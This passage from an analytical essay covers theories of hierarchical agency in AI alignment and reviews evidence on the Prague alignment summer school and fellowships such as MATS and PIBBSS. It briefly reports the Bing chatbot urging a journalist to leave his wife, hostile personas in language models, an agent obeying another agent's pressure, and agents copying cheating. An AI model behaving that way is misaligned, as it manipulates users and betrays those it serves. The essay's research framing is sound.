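| Flip the coin | Choose either | 50% |

Flipping is player 1's single best decision, so player 1 has intent. If player 2 wants the coins to differ and is equally afraid of being predictable, player 2 has intent too.

The pair does not. If both players flip, each of the four possible results has a probability of 1/4, so the value for the pair is:

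V(flip, flip) = ¼[u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT)]

Flipping gives the pair an average of the utilities of the four results, and an average can't be higher than its highest term. The pair can always do at least as well by directly choosing a result it likes best, so no utility function makes flipping the only best decision. If both players had chosen heads, the pair could have had intent, because a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for everything else would make that the only best decision.

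The model meets Kulveit's first requirement and part of the third, since it describes any group with the same kind of beliefs and utilities as a person. But its test for joint intent is too easy to pass. Two strangers in different cities who both order soup pass it, because their decisions are the only optimal ones under a utility function that values only "both order soup". They wouldn't count under Dennett's stance, because treating them as a pair doesn't help us predict anything. The model also covers only a single decision, so it can't describe a cult that gradually changes its members.

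Kosoy called the model extremely simplistic and thought a full theory would first need a better account of single agents. Kosoy wasn't entirely convinced by the hierarchical approach, but thought researchers should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent. If the answer covers the human mind, alignment researchers may be able to treat a person as a single agent even if the mind has many parts.

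### Coalitions instead of hierarchies

Ngo preferred the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical". In a scale-free theory, the same description works at every level. A theory with three layers that do different jobs is hierarchical but not scale-free. Coalitions usually consist of smaller coalitions, as a political party consists of factions, which consist of interest groups.

*The Viable System Model & Multi-Scale Agency* illustrates the difference. It translates Stafford Beer's work on how organisations control themselves into active inference. Beer's model has five functions: operations, coordination, management, strategy and identity. These do different jobs, though the essay allows one level's managers to act as basic units for the level above. The essay describes its formulas as approximate and assumes that the basic agents exist.

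Ngo also asked what kind of group rational agents would want to form. The usual answer, which follows from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, is that the group should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much of a cake as possible. If Alice gets a share x and her weight is w, the group's utility is:

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x)

If w is above 1/2, Alice gets the whole cake, and if it is below 1/2, Bob does. At exactly 1/2, the group is indifferent to who gets it, so a tiny incentive could decide the matter. No value of w makes the group prefer an equal split.

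Tossing a coin for the cake would be fair, but an expected-utility agent can't prefer a lottery to both of its possible results. The loser would also have a reason to break the agreement. And the group has to learn its members' preferences, which gives them an incentive to lie.

Ngo therefore suggested that agents should agree on a procedure that each of them does best by following. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. For a more complicated agent, Ngo proposed prediction markets to combine the parts' beliefs, auctions to decide which part controls an action, and votes to combine their values. The market prices would then be the whole agent's beliefs, and the results of the votes would be its goals. Ngo hoped that bargaining between expected-utility agents would lead to something like this, but has not proved it.

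Some readers doubted that any scale-free theory could predict much. Ants in a colony cooperate largely because they survive or die out together, and a firm can plan ten years ahead only if no competitor can bankrupt it sooner. To predict how such groups behave, we need to know which level selection acts on, and a theory that treats all levels alike leaves that out.

### The formal results so far

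The clearest mathematical progress is in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025). They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and define its utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability, as in active inference. They ask whether agents can combine into a larger agent that makes all of them better off.

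Two obvious ways to combine distributions are to average the probabilities or to multiply them. For two agents with equal weight, multiplying gives:

P(o) = √(P₁(o) · P₂(o)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each agent's welfare is the average of log Pᵢ(o) under whichever distribution determines the outcome.

Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing dinner. Both strongly favour pizza but disagree about the alternatives:

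| Who decides | Pizza | Curry | Sushi | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 for Ann |
| Ben alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.358 for Ben |
| Both, by averaging | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 for each |
| Both, by multiplying | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 for each |

Averaging makes both worse off, because it works like choosing one of them at random to decide, and each dislikes what the other might pick. Multiplying makes both better off, because it lowers the probability of anything either of them dislikes and so makes pizza more likely.

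Lee and colleagues proved that averaging can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Multiplying can make everyone better off, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, the combined probability always lies between the members' probabilities. If Ann wants pizza with a probability of 80% and Ben with 60%, multiplying gives about 71%, which is better for Ben but worse for Ann. Even with three or more outcomes, some groups have no positive weights that benefit everyone.

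The theory suits neural networks because language models learn by maximising log-probability, and most add up scores in the last layer before converting them into probabilities, which has the same effect as multiplying distributions. Lee and colleagues used the theory to study the "Waluigi effect", in which encouraging a helpful persona in a language model also strengthens its hostile opposite. They proved that, for small changes, drawing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the helpful one. The proof applies to their theoretical model, and engineers would still have to check how well the result carries over to training.

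The combined agent is a distribution just like its members, so the theory meets the requirement that every level has the same type. The combined agent also has a kind of belief and goal. But the theory doesn't let the whole have goals about its parts, and it fails in the cult example. Once a member's distribution has become identical to the cult's, the theory gives a welfare change of exactly zero, because it measures welfare by what members want now and doesn't account for what they wanted before they joined.

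Any distribution can also be split into parts in many ways, so the mathematics alone doesn't show that a language model contains subagents, or which division would help us predict the model.

Other work has concentrated on agents at the same level, a subject ACS considered easier than hierarchical agency and hoped would help with the larger problem. Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Kovarik co-wrote *Free-energy equilibria*, a 2024 workshop paper on interactions between boundedly rational agents. This was presumably the preprint Kulveit had said was coming. *Body-Reservoir Governance in Repeated Games* (2026) cites it.

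Two papers add coalitions to the mathematics of free energy. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) measures what a coalition contributes beyond its members and smaller groups. If two agents can achieve 2 and 3 units alone and 7 together, the pair contributes the extra 2. A negative number means they get in each other's way. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) uses the same approach and gives more valuable coalitions exponentially higher probabilities, as in the Boltzmann rule. This helps explain which agents should work together, but we can't learn from a coalition's value what it believes or wants from its members.

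### Serving someone with conflicting aims

Kulveit's main practical reason for wanting a theory is the self-unalignment problem, the question of how an AI system should serve a person whose own aims conflict. If someone wants both to watch television and to study, for example, an AI system can follow those wishes in several ways, with very different results.

The problem also arises when an AI system serves several parties. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Kulveit didn't dispute what most people thought, that this was a plain failure of alignment, but pointed out that the chatbot's behaviour also fitted some of the wishes behind its instructions. Microsoft had told it to be engaging, and the journalist got a famous story. When an AI system's instructions contradict each other, someone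 can interpret them so that whatever it does counts as obeying.

People deal with inner conflict in different ways. One desire may suppress the others, or someone may decide that a childhood wish was foolish and disregard it. Kulveit hoped for a mind in which each part benefits from belonging to the whole, and wanted a theory precise enough to define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its parts. An AI system that learns people's conflicting wishes may also change them. We would want to allow some change, since people's values develop, but we have no formal account of which changes are fair.

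Yudkowsky's older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Kulveit didn't consider this a solution, because it has no equations for how those wishes should develop.

Leaving the problem to future AI assistants is also risky, because a compromise between parts of limited ability may not last once they become more capable. Kulveit suggested testing this with board games, by checking whether the chances of winning from the same position change when the players are stronger. In chess they often do, since strong players rarely waste an extra pawn. Similarly, a small advantage for one of an AI system's goals could matter more as the system improves.

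It is less clear whether AI systems have parts that are agents. One sceptical reader expected advanced systems to have separate components with different abilities but thought that treating them as agents would be of little use. Kulveit expected such systems to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is. Researchers working on shard theory, an account of how people and trained networks develop values, took a similar view. They noted that we can describe a three-layer network as one agent or as three agents that send each other messages, and that training works the same way in both cases. The three-agent description becomes useful only if the layers specialise in different goals, which researchers can investigate in real networks.

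### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky criticized ACS's priorities. He thought the alignment interface between developers and a single AI system was far harder and deadlier than the others the group wanted to study, and required different skills. An employee who sells a company's code is a serious security problem, for example, but solving it doesn't teach anyone how to build a very capable AI system that won't kill people. He also suspected that researchers were turning to politics and cooperation because nobody had a plan for the technical problem.

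Kulveit replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky seemed to imagine a sudden jump from systems too weak to help with alignment to systems strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expected mostly continuous progress, in which the most powerful AI system would remain weaker than the rest of the world combined. In that case, no company could use its first powerful system to settle politics for everyone, and people would have to keep a whole ecosystem of AI systems, firms and states under control. Politics might also change a great deal before the most dangerous systems arrived.

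Other researchers weren't persuaded that continuity was the real disagreement. One had reacted much as Yudkowsky did without disagreeing about continuity, and another thought Kulveit had combined several assumptions that could be true or false separately. They had a point, because progress could be gradual while the technical problem remained by far the hardest, and competing AI systems are no safer if none of them is aligned with anyone.

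Kulveit's stronger reply was that we don't know what success at the technical problem would mean. If people and institutions have conflicting aims, developers who can make an AI system pursue any goal still have to choose one. Yudkowsky's argument supports putting more effort into technical alignment, but developers can't use it to decide which goal to choose.

### Firms and states that no longer need people

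If progress is gradual, existing superagents may become dangerous before any AI system tries to take over. A firm already does part of its thinking in spreadsheets and other software. It could move more and more of this work to AI systems and carry on as a firm while the people in it lost their influence, even if no AI system disobeyed anyone.

Kulveit compared this with countries that are rich in oil or diamonds. A state that lives off its oil has less practical reason to treat its citizens well than one that depends on their work. Filan objected that Norway and Australia have plenty of natural resources and are democracies. Kulveit answered that good institutions probably came first in those countries, and that he expected only a general correlation. If the comparison holds, people should strengthen institutions before AI replaces most of their work, because doing so afterwards may be much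 harder.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit co-wrote, developed this into a general argument that people could gradually lose influence over the main systems of society until the result was an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile AI system. According to the paper, preventing this would take research, regulation and international coordination, including ways to strengthen human influence. The paper has probably made the concerns behind hierarchical agency more concrete than any theorem has, but it relies on arguments about incentives and doesn't provide the missing mathematics.

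*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This assumption is significant because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and customers. A society in which most people had lost their income and influence might struggle to maintain these, or might stop the process through unrest. The scenario is more convincing if AI systems can keep the economy running by the time people lose control of it.

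### What groups of AI agents do

ACS has also run experiments in which language models negotiate or combine their preferences. In one of its examples, two AI systems negotiate the sale of a car. If the seller's system insists that the offer is amazing and the buyer must accept it, the buyer's system shouldn't simply obey, even though its developers normally want it to follow instructions. Tests with one user and one AI system can easily miss this kind of problem.

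A problem that appears only in groups isn't necessarily evidence for a hierarchical theory, though. Suppose one agent in a network starts cheating on its tasks and its neighbours copy it. A developer who tested each agent separately could miss this, but a model of contagion could explain the spread without assuming that the network has beliefs or goals.

To look for evidence of a superagent, researchers could block the agents that cheat and see whether others take over their role, or whether the group starts to pressure its honest members. If the network kept reaching the same result in new ways, and its goal predicted this better than the habits of individual agents did, the intentional stance would be useful for the network as well as for its agents.

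## What can four days of lectures change in a participant?

In four days, a participant could gain some useful knowledge, a few new contacts, a stronger wish to work on alignment, or a line on a CV that helps with the next application. Four days is too short to become an expert on embedded agents or bounded rationality.

No one appears to have published a study of what happened to the school's participants afterwards. The organisers have not released a participant survey either, and the Long-Term Future Fund listed its 2022 grant without giving reasons. The school has run six times, but this shows only that organisers, donors and applicants expected it to be worthwhile.

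Even a full record of participants' later careers would not easily show the school's effect. AI Safety Camp, where participants do their own research, also ran in Prague in October 2018, and someone who seems to have helped organise the two events wrote that many people attended both. If one of those people later took a job in alignment, it would be hard to tell whether either event had helped.

A lottery among equally promising applicants would give a clearer answer, but it would need a lot of people. If 20% of those who lost the lottery and 30% of those who won it went on to work in alignment, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The school plans for 120 to 150 participants. For now, the evidence consists of a few personal accounts and research on similar events.

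### Knowledge

The attendee who summarised the 2018 school wrote that after three days the memories were already starting to fade, and wasn't sure what would last. The attendee was one of several people who found Demski's talk on probability and value confusing and asked what it meant.

The same person's notes on Krakovna's lecture are much better, explaining both the problem with the vase and Krakovna's solution. So a careful listener could explain a lecture on a concrete problem several days later, but had trouble with a more abstract one. Most participants probably remembered less, since few people write up 15 hours of talks, and this attendee also got Filan's feedback on the notes.

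Research on short courses for doctoral students is discouraging. For *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (2017), Feldon, Jeong and colleagues followed 294 students starting life science doctorates at 53 American institutions. Of these, 48 had attended a boot camp of two days to two weeks or a summer programme of four to eight weeks. Each student submitted a piece of scientific writing before the doctorate and after each of the first two years, and two experts scored it without knowing who had written it. The researchers also counted publications and surveyed the students on things like confidence and a sense of belonging to the research community.

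One study compared students who had attended a short course with students who hadn't, on 115 measures. After correction for the number of tests, none of the differences was significant. Before the correction, two or four comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold, depending on the background factors controlled for, and all of these favoured the students who had not attended. About six would pass by chance if the courses had no effect.

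Earlier surveys had found that participants liked such courses a lot. Feldon and colleagues suggested that people mistake a course's intensity for its effectiveness. Students usually learn more when teaching is spread out. For example, students who took a statistics course over six months did better on tests than those who covered the same material in eight weeks. But learners tend to feel that concentrated teaching works better, so even very enthusiastic feedback from Prague would be weak evidence of how much people had learned.

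Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, raised several objections to the study. The 48 students had attended programmes with different aims, so averaging over all of them could hide what each did well. A course that improves grant writing, for example, may have no effect on statistics. The samples were also small. With groups of 48 and 246, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, and correcting for 115 tests lowers that chance. The study could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, although the results for the skills that the courses most often taught did not suggest one.

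Word also objects that doctoral students learn much of what a boot camp covers in their first two years, so those who skipped it can catch up. This objection matters more for the school, because most participants in Prague probably can't take a course on embedded agency at their own university. They may therefore keep their lead over people who stayed at home, but they may also forget more, with no later course to refresh their memory.

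Short courses also make sense where experts are scarce. A Google DeepMind researcher might give a talk in Prague but is unlikely to teach there for a semester. *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* attributes the popularity of short courses partly to their low cost and small time commitment, and describes them as common in fields where the necessary skills change quickly.

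Word was defending the two-day programming workshops of Software Carpentry and Data Carpentry. In a survey of 530 past participants, 77% said they were more confident with the tools they had learned, and the share who used them daily rose by 14.5 percentage points. The survey had no comparison group, and people who liked the workshops may have been more likely to answer. Still, people can report fairly accurately whether they use a tool every day, even if they are bad at judging how well they understand it.

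These workshops are quite different from a lecture series. Instructors teach a few skills that people can use immediately, participants write code along with them, and anyone who gets stuck puts up a coloured sticky note. Surgeons' boot camps are also practical and often use simulated operations and emergencies. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of courses for future ear, nose and throat surgeons, found benefits in the first six months but described the lasting effects as uncertain.

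There is good evidence that students learn more when they do something in class than when they only listen. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies of undergraduate courses. Across 158 of them, exam scores were 0.47 standard deviations higher with active learning, such as solving problems in groups, than with traditional lectures, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile of the class to the 68th. In the 67 studies of failure rates, 33.8% of students failed under lecturing and 21.8% under active learning. The effect on exam scores was about the same in the most rigorous experiments, including those that assigned students at random.

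The size of the benefit is less certain. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures* combined studies of one well-defined method of active learning and found that achievement improved by only 0.29 standard deviations, though the failure rates were almost the same as in the larger analysis. "Active learning" can also mean many things, and *Use of a specific set of learner-centered evidence-based teaching practices* points out that the original studies often barely described it. The instructors who tried it were volunteers and may have been unusually keen teachers.

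Freeman and colleagues compared lectures with active learning, so their results don't imply that people learn nothing from lectures. Their students were undergraduates preparing for exams, while participants in Prague are mostly researchers or doctoral students who chose to be there. The effect may be a different size in Prague, but it probably has the same direction. Participants should learn more from an hour spent working out the penalty for breaking a vase than from an hour of hearing about it.

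The school could keep its lectures and add activities to them. In some of the studies, activities took up only 10–15% of class time. Classes of up to 50 students benefited most, but classes of more than 110 also improved, so a lecturer could set problems even in a plenary session.

The school includes workshops, and participants may well learn most in them, but the organisers haven't said how many hours these take up or what people do in them. A workshop is effectively a lecture if the person running it talks over slides for an hour.

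### What recordings can replace

People who can't come to Prague can watch many of the talks in an archive of recordings, which the sixth school's organisers pointed to in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026*. Recordings have advantages for learning the material. A viewer can pause Demski's argument to work through an example. They can also spread 15 hours of talks over a month, which should help them remember more.

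People often don't get round to reading papers, even when they are easy to find online. Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, studied 25 computer science conferences whose papers were easy to find online, using data from a scheduling app in which people marked the talks that interested them. Some of these talks clashed with others, so the researchers could compare papers that a person had a good chance to hear about with papers they had probably missed. According to iSchools' *Knowledge Diffusion at Academic Conferences*, people cited papers without a clash about 50% more often.

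Some of the papers people later cited came from talks they hadn't planned to hear. The same could happen in Prague, where someone who comes for interpretability may sit through a lecture on bounded rationality and find it useful, even though they would probably have skipped it in an archive.

The result suggests that getting people to attend a talk is much more effective than just making the material available. Attendees can also ask questions, as Demski's confused listeners did. But the comparison was with written papers, and a good recording may be a closer substitute for a talk. A citation also doesn't prove that someone understood the paper.

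### Contacts

Attending in person can help participants find collaborators, which watching a recording can't. Before deciding to work with someone, people need to know what that person is interested in now, whether they have time, and whether the two of them get on. Little of this is on a university web page. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) cites a 2015 survey which found that one in six collaborators who worked in different places had met at a conference.

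Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, tested the effect of a brief meeting at Harvard Medical School in early 2012. About 400 researchers each attended one of three evening events, as required to apply for a medical imaging grant. The organisers assigned them at random to rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 90 minutes, the researchers took turns explaining their ideas beside a poster and walking round to hear others'. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the participants' posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could still find each other.

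Pairs who had shared a room applied for a grant together 0.28% of the time, compared with 0.16% for pairs who had come on the same night but sat in different rooms. This is a 75% increase, but it is small in absolute terms, since 19 pairs from the same room collaborated and about 11 would have been expected to anyway. The result was significant at the 5% or 10% level, depending on the statistical model, so chance remains a possible explanation. Two thirds of the applications included only one person from the events, so most applicants still found their partners elsewhere.

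A school with 130 participants has 8,385 possible pairs. If every pair got to know each other about as well as the researchers who shared a room for 90 minutes at Harvard, and the effect was the same, there would be about ten additional collaborations. The true number could easily be lower, because the Harvard researchers worked in the same area and had a grant deadline a few weeks later. It could also be higher, because participants in Prague have four days together and many of them may not know anyone else in the field.

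*Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) examines Scialog conferences, which resemble the school more closely. They last three days and bring together about 50 early-career scientists and 10 senior ones. The organisers use an algorithm to assign people to discussion groups, and at the end participants form teams and apply for funding.

For one of these conferences, the researchers compared the real timetable with 2,500 alternatives the organisers could just as well have chosen. The pairs who later teamed up had more contact under the real timetable than they would have had under more than 99% of the alternatives, which is strong evidence that the meetings caused some of the collaborations. Among people who didn't already know each other, sharing a session of three or four people multiplied the chance of teaming up by 8.7.

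The effect was far larger than at Harvard, presumably because the groups were smaller and people had to choose partners before going home. Zajdela and colleagues measured this effect by whether people applied together. They found no significant relationship between the time people had spent together and whether their proposal won funding, so the meetings produced more teams but not necessarily better ones.

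Zajdela and Landry later looked at teams of three from the same series of conferences. They measured contact by dividing the length of a session by the number of people in it, because in a larger group each person hears less from each of the others. Applying their formula to a few typical situations gives:

| Situation | People | Length | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation over coffee | 3 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
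| Small workshop | 10 | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Filan's audience in 2018 | 30 | 60 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Plenary session at a large school | 130 | 60 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

Dividing fifteen hours of talks by the 130 people in the room would give about seven minutes of contact each, less than the ten minutes each person gets in a half-hour conversation among three. Even seven minutes overstates the contact, because the formula assumes that everyone speaks for the same amount of time, and in a lecture one person does nearly all the talking.

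At the conferences, ten more minutes of contact with all three people present was associated with 22 times higher odds that they would form a team, compared with 2.4 times higher odds when only two of the three had met. These are correlations, but they fit the earlier evidence from the alternative timetables. Organisers who want participants to work together would probably do better to put them in groups of three or four than to rely on coffee breaks. It is unclear how much the school does this.

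Another test came in 2012, when the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting at the last minute because of Hurricane Isaac. Using data on 17,467 academics, Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, found that the cancellation reduced an academic's likelihood of co-writing an article with another expected attendee by 16%. They also found that collaborations between conference attendees led to more successful articles, especially when the team was new or its members worked in different places. That is encouraging for the school, whose participants often come from different universities.

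Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) studied the same cancellation using data on 29,142 articles and found that presenting a paper at a conference increases its academic impact. In Prague, mainly the lecturers would benefit in this way. Other participants would have to tell people about their work in workshops and conversations.

The one striking personal account from Prague comes from a different event, the Epistea Summer Experiment, a 2019 workshop on group rationality held back-to-back with that year's school. One participant later reported finding two close friends there. One became a collaborator, whom the participant probably wouldn't have met otherwise. The other became a co-founder, whom the participant would probably have met anyway, but without forming a strong enough bond before the pandemic. In a survey at the end of the workshop, participants said they would now feel comfortable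 asking roughly eight more people for help with rationality.

This account is unusually careful because it considers what would have happened without the workshop. But people who made no lasting friends had less reason to write about the workshop. It was also far more sociable than a lecture course, with six days of team games, role play and a campfire. Many participants had attended similar events before. People at the school may form such friendships too, though probably less often if they spend most of the day in lectures.

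### Motivation

A short event can change what people decide to do even if they forget most of the lectures. A doctoral student may already worry about AI but not know that research jobs in alignment exist, or may assume that they are only for people at famous universities. Meeting someone a few years older who has such a job could change that. It can also be useful for a participant to learn in only four days that they find alignment research boring or frustrating.

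The best evidence comes from a randomised trial with much younger people, reported in *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2024). The applicants were strong American high-school students interested in science and engineering, many of them from groups underrepresented in those fields. An elite technical university offered some of them a place on a six-week residential programme, a one-week residential programme or a six-month online programme with a short campus visit. Applicants who were not offered a place served as a control group.

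Six years after finishing high school, 52% of the control group had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 64% of students offered either residential programme. Of those offered the online programme, 55% had such a degree, which was not significantly different from the control group.

Surprisingly, the one-week programme worked as well as the six-week one. The students seem to have benefited from learning how to apply to good universities, which didn't require them to remember much science. They applied to more ambitious universities and were more likely to graduate because they had got in. The programmes took place in the summer before they had to apply, when this information was most useful.

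The school could work similarly for someone about to finish a doctorate. A conversation in July about which research programmes exist and how they choose applicants might lead to an application in September. But adults who apply for a course on AI alignment have often already made up their minds. They also have no equivalent of the university application, which nearly all of the high-school students were going to make anyway. The trial shows that a week can have large effects at the right moment, but it is unclear whether the school reaches most participants at such a moment.

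Studies without random assignment can make summer programmes look more effective than they are. The Pullias Center's *Students double down on STEM careers after college summer bridge programs* reports that students who attend these programmes are twice as likely to pursue a career in science or technology as students who don't, but those who attend may well have been more interested in science to begin with. Cohodes and colleagues warned that selection may account for much of the benefit found in observational studies of high-school programmes. The same problem would affect any survey that compared the Prague school's participants with people who never applied.

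The organisers could easily find out whether participants' plans change, especially among the newcomers they have been trying to reach. They could ask everyone before the school what they expect to be doing in two years, and then check what they did. This would show how many people changed direction, though it wouldn't replace a control group.

### A signal to employers

A place at the school could also help someone whose knowledge and plans didn't change. An employer or research programme with hundreds of applications has to judge people quickly, and may take admission to the school as a sign that the organisers assessed the applicant and were impressed.

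How much an employer can learn from attendance depends on how selective the school is. Suppose that 20% of the applicants for a job are strong candidates, and that all of the applicants once applied to the school. If the school accepted 60% of the strong ones and 30% of the rest, a former participant has a 33% chance of being strong. If it accepted 80% and 60%, the chance is only 25%, and an employer should give attendance little weight.

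The school's acceptance rate is not public. In *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025*, the organisers described the people they had already accepted as a very strong cohort, but still had places to fill about four weeks before the school. This doesn't suggest that the school was extremely selective that year, although the organisers may have preferred to leave places empty rather than accept weak participants.

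Cohodes and colleagues found possible evidence that the six-week programme worked partly as a signal when students applied to the university that ran it, but no similar evidence for the one-week programme. A four-day school is probably a weak signal too. The organisers' announcements mention no exam or assessed project, and a lecturer who has met 130 people in a few days can't say much about most of them in a reference. A participant who impresses a lecturer in a workshop and stays in touch might be an exception.

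A signal also helps the field less than it helps the participant. If a research programme has 30 places and someone gets one because of the school, another applicant is turned away. Alignment research benefits only if the person who got the place is better suited to the work than the person turned away.

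## What do mentored fellowships achieve, and how do the formats compare?

In a comment on the attendee's summary of the August 2018 school, someone who appears to have been an organiser explained how it differed from AI Safety Camp, which ran in Prague that October. The school was run like an academic summer school, with talks, coffee breaks and social events, but little time for participants' own research. The camp complemented it by offering plenty of time for independent research, but had little structure, no talks by senior researchers and no university backing.

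AI Safety Camp asked participants to prepare for seven weeks in online study groups of three to five people. They then spent ten days in Prague working in teams on narrow research questions, and aimed to publish a paper, a long blog post or some code. The suggested topics included agent foundations, value learning and side effects, which were also lecture topics at the school. Someone could have heard Krakovna explain relative reachability at the school in August and tried to improve on it at the camp in October.

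A mentored fellowship gives participants more time than the camp did and an experienced researcher who follows their work. It also costs far more per person, so it must achieve far more to be worth the money.

### From application to finished paper

MATS is the largest research fellowship in AI safety, according to Ryan Kidd, who helps run it. The name used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. The summer 2026 cohort had room for about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Many MATS mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

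Applicants for that cohort had until mid-January to complete a form that took an hour or two. Over the next two months, they could face reference checks, coding tests, trial tasks and interviews, depending on the mentors they had chosen (MATS, 2026). Successful applicants heard by early April and started in June.

In the first few weeks, a fellow and their mentor usually work out a project together, and the fellow writes a research plan. The two then meet regularly. A separate research manager helps when a project gets stuck or a conference deadline is near. After 12 weeks, the fellow presents a poster at a symposium.

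Most fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months. This extension requires their mentor's endorsement and a good result in a double-blind review of their work so far. According to the guide, about 75% of fellows continue, and MATS later raised the figure to over 80%. The extension accounts for about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. A typical fellow gets support for most of a year, so "a 12-week fellowship" is a misleading description.

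In a 2024 survey by MATS, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same about the other fellows. Mentors with little time or experience were less useful. A few alumni also mentioned downsides. One had strained their relationship with their doctoral supervisor by leaving temporarily to do unrelated work, and another thought they would have become a better engineer if they had stayed in their old job.

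### PIBBSS and its links with Prague

PIBBSS is much smaller and closer to the theory taught in Prague. The organisation behind it is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), but the fellowship keeps its old name. It pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics with alignment mentors for about three months. Applicants don't need a project in mind. PIBBSS helps them develop one and find a mentor through several rounds of interviews.

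The first PIBBSS fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Fellows could work from a shared office in Prague, and their second retreat took place near the city right before or after that year's school. Gajdova was on the organising team. PIBBSS reported that its organisers gave a talk at the school on the kinds of reasoning alignment researchers rely on, one of the few talks from the 2022 school whose subject is known. The fellowship's speakers included the biologist Michael Levin, who spoke about hierarchical agency in living things.

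About five fellows worked on agent foundations and four on the alignment of complex systems. Roughly half of the projects in these two areas and a third theoretical area, digital minds, gained momentum. The organisers thought theory was relatively easy for newcomers from other fields because they already knew much of the vocabulary. For example, a philosopher who studies decisions and an alignment researcher who studies agents ask similar questions. Fellows had more trouble applying ideas from fields like evolutionary biology to neural network training, and those who managed it usually already knew some machine learning.

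The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress, but that too little of it had been written up. They suspected this was partly because academic habits led fellows to aim for full papers, when a blog post would have reached other researchers sooner. They also believed that the programme had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk. That lack of prior knowledge makes the effect plausible, but the organisers were judging their own programme while applying for money to repeat it.

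PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 fellowship lists 12 fellows. Baram Sosis tried ways to measure what language models believe while they reason step by step, and attempted to apply models of bounded rationality to them. Magdalena Wache completed a paper on how causes at different levels of description relate to each other. Agustín Martinez Suñé received an informal postdoctoral job offer, which the organisers credited to the fellowship. Six of the eight mentors who rated the results gave them at least 7 out of 10. The organisers concluded that fellows needed more support after the programme ended.

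PIBBSS had moved to London by then and also ran its summer 2026 fellowship there. It announced its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026. It keeps some connection with Prague through its alumni. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2023 fellowship lists ACS among the places where alumni went to work.

### What MATS alumni do afterwards

In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS reported 527 alumni and more than 200 publications. It said that 80% of those who finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. MATS collected these figures itself and didn't explain how it traced alumni or what counted as working in safety.

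The 2024 survey is older but easier to assess. MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or internship or independently, and 68% had published some, most commonly as a post on the web forum LessWrong. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of those who didn't reply were also doing alignment research. It is probably closer to the top of this range, because many of them had presumably stayed in the field too.

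MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It did not report a response rate, but Kidd counted 446 alumni in an appeal for 2026 funding, so perhaps a little over a quarter replied. MATS treats the results as an upper limit because successful alumni are more likely to answer.

The analysis breaks down 106 of the replies by cohort. About 64% of these alumni had published something since the fellowship, and about a third had a paper at a leading conference. Of the 20 from the three earliest cohorts in the breakdown, 17 had published, compared with 12 of the 33 from the two latest. The difference is probably due to how long papers take, so an evaluation after a few months will underestimate a fellowship's output.

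The figures on jobs are less useful. The breakdown lists about 95% of respondents as working at AI safety organisations and about 81% at leading AI companies, but the text below it gives the share at safety organisations as 50–80% or more. The categories may overlap, or the analysis may contain an error.

Survey respondents also said how MATS had helped them. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional contacts (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS concluded that contacts and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true only if the last three answers are added together.

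### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has changed a lot since 2018. It now runs part-time and online, and participants work in project teams with a research lead. Its organisers paid the research firm Arb $10,000 to assess its impact. Holton and Yagudin wrote the assessment. They were more independent than the camp's staff, but Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp. Leech later spoke at the 2025 school in Prague.

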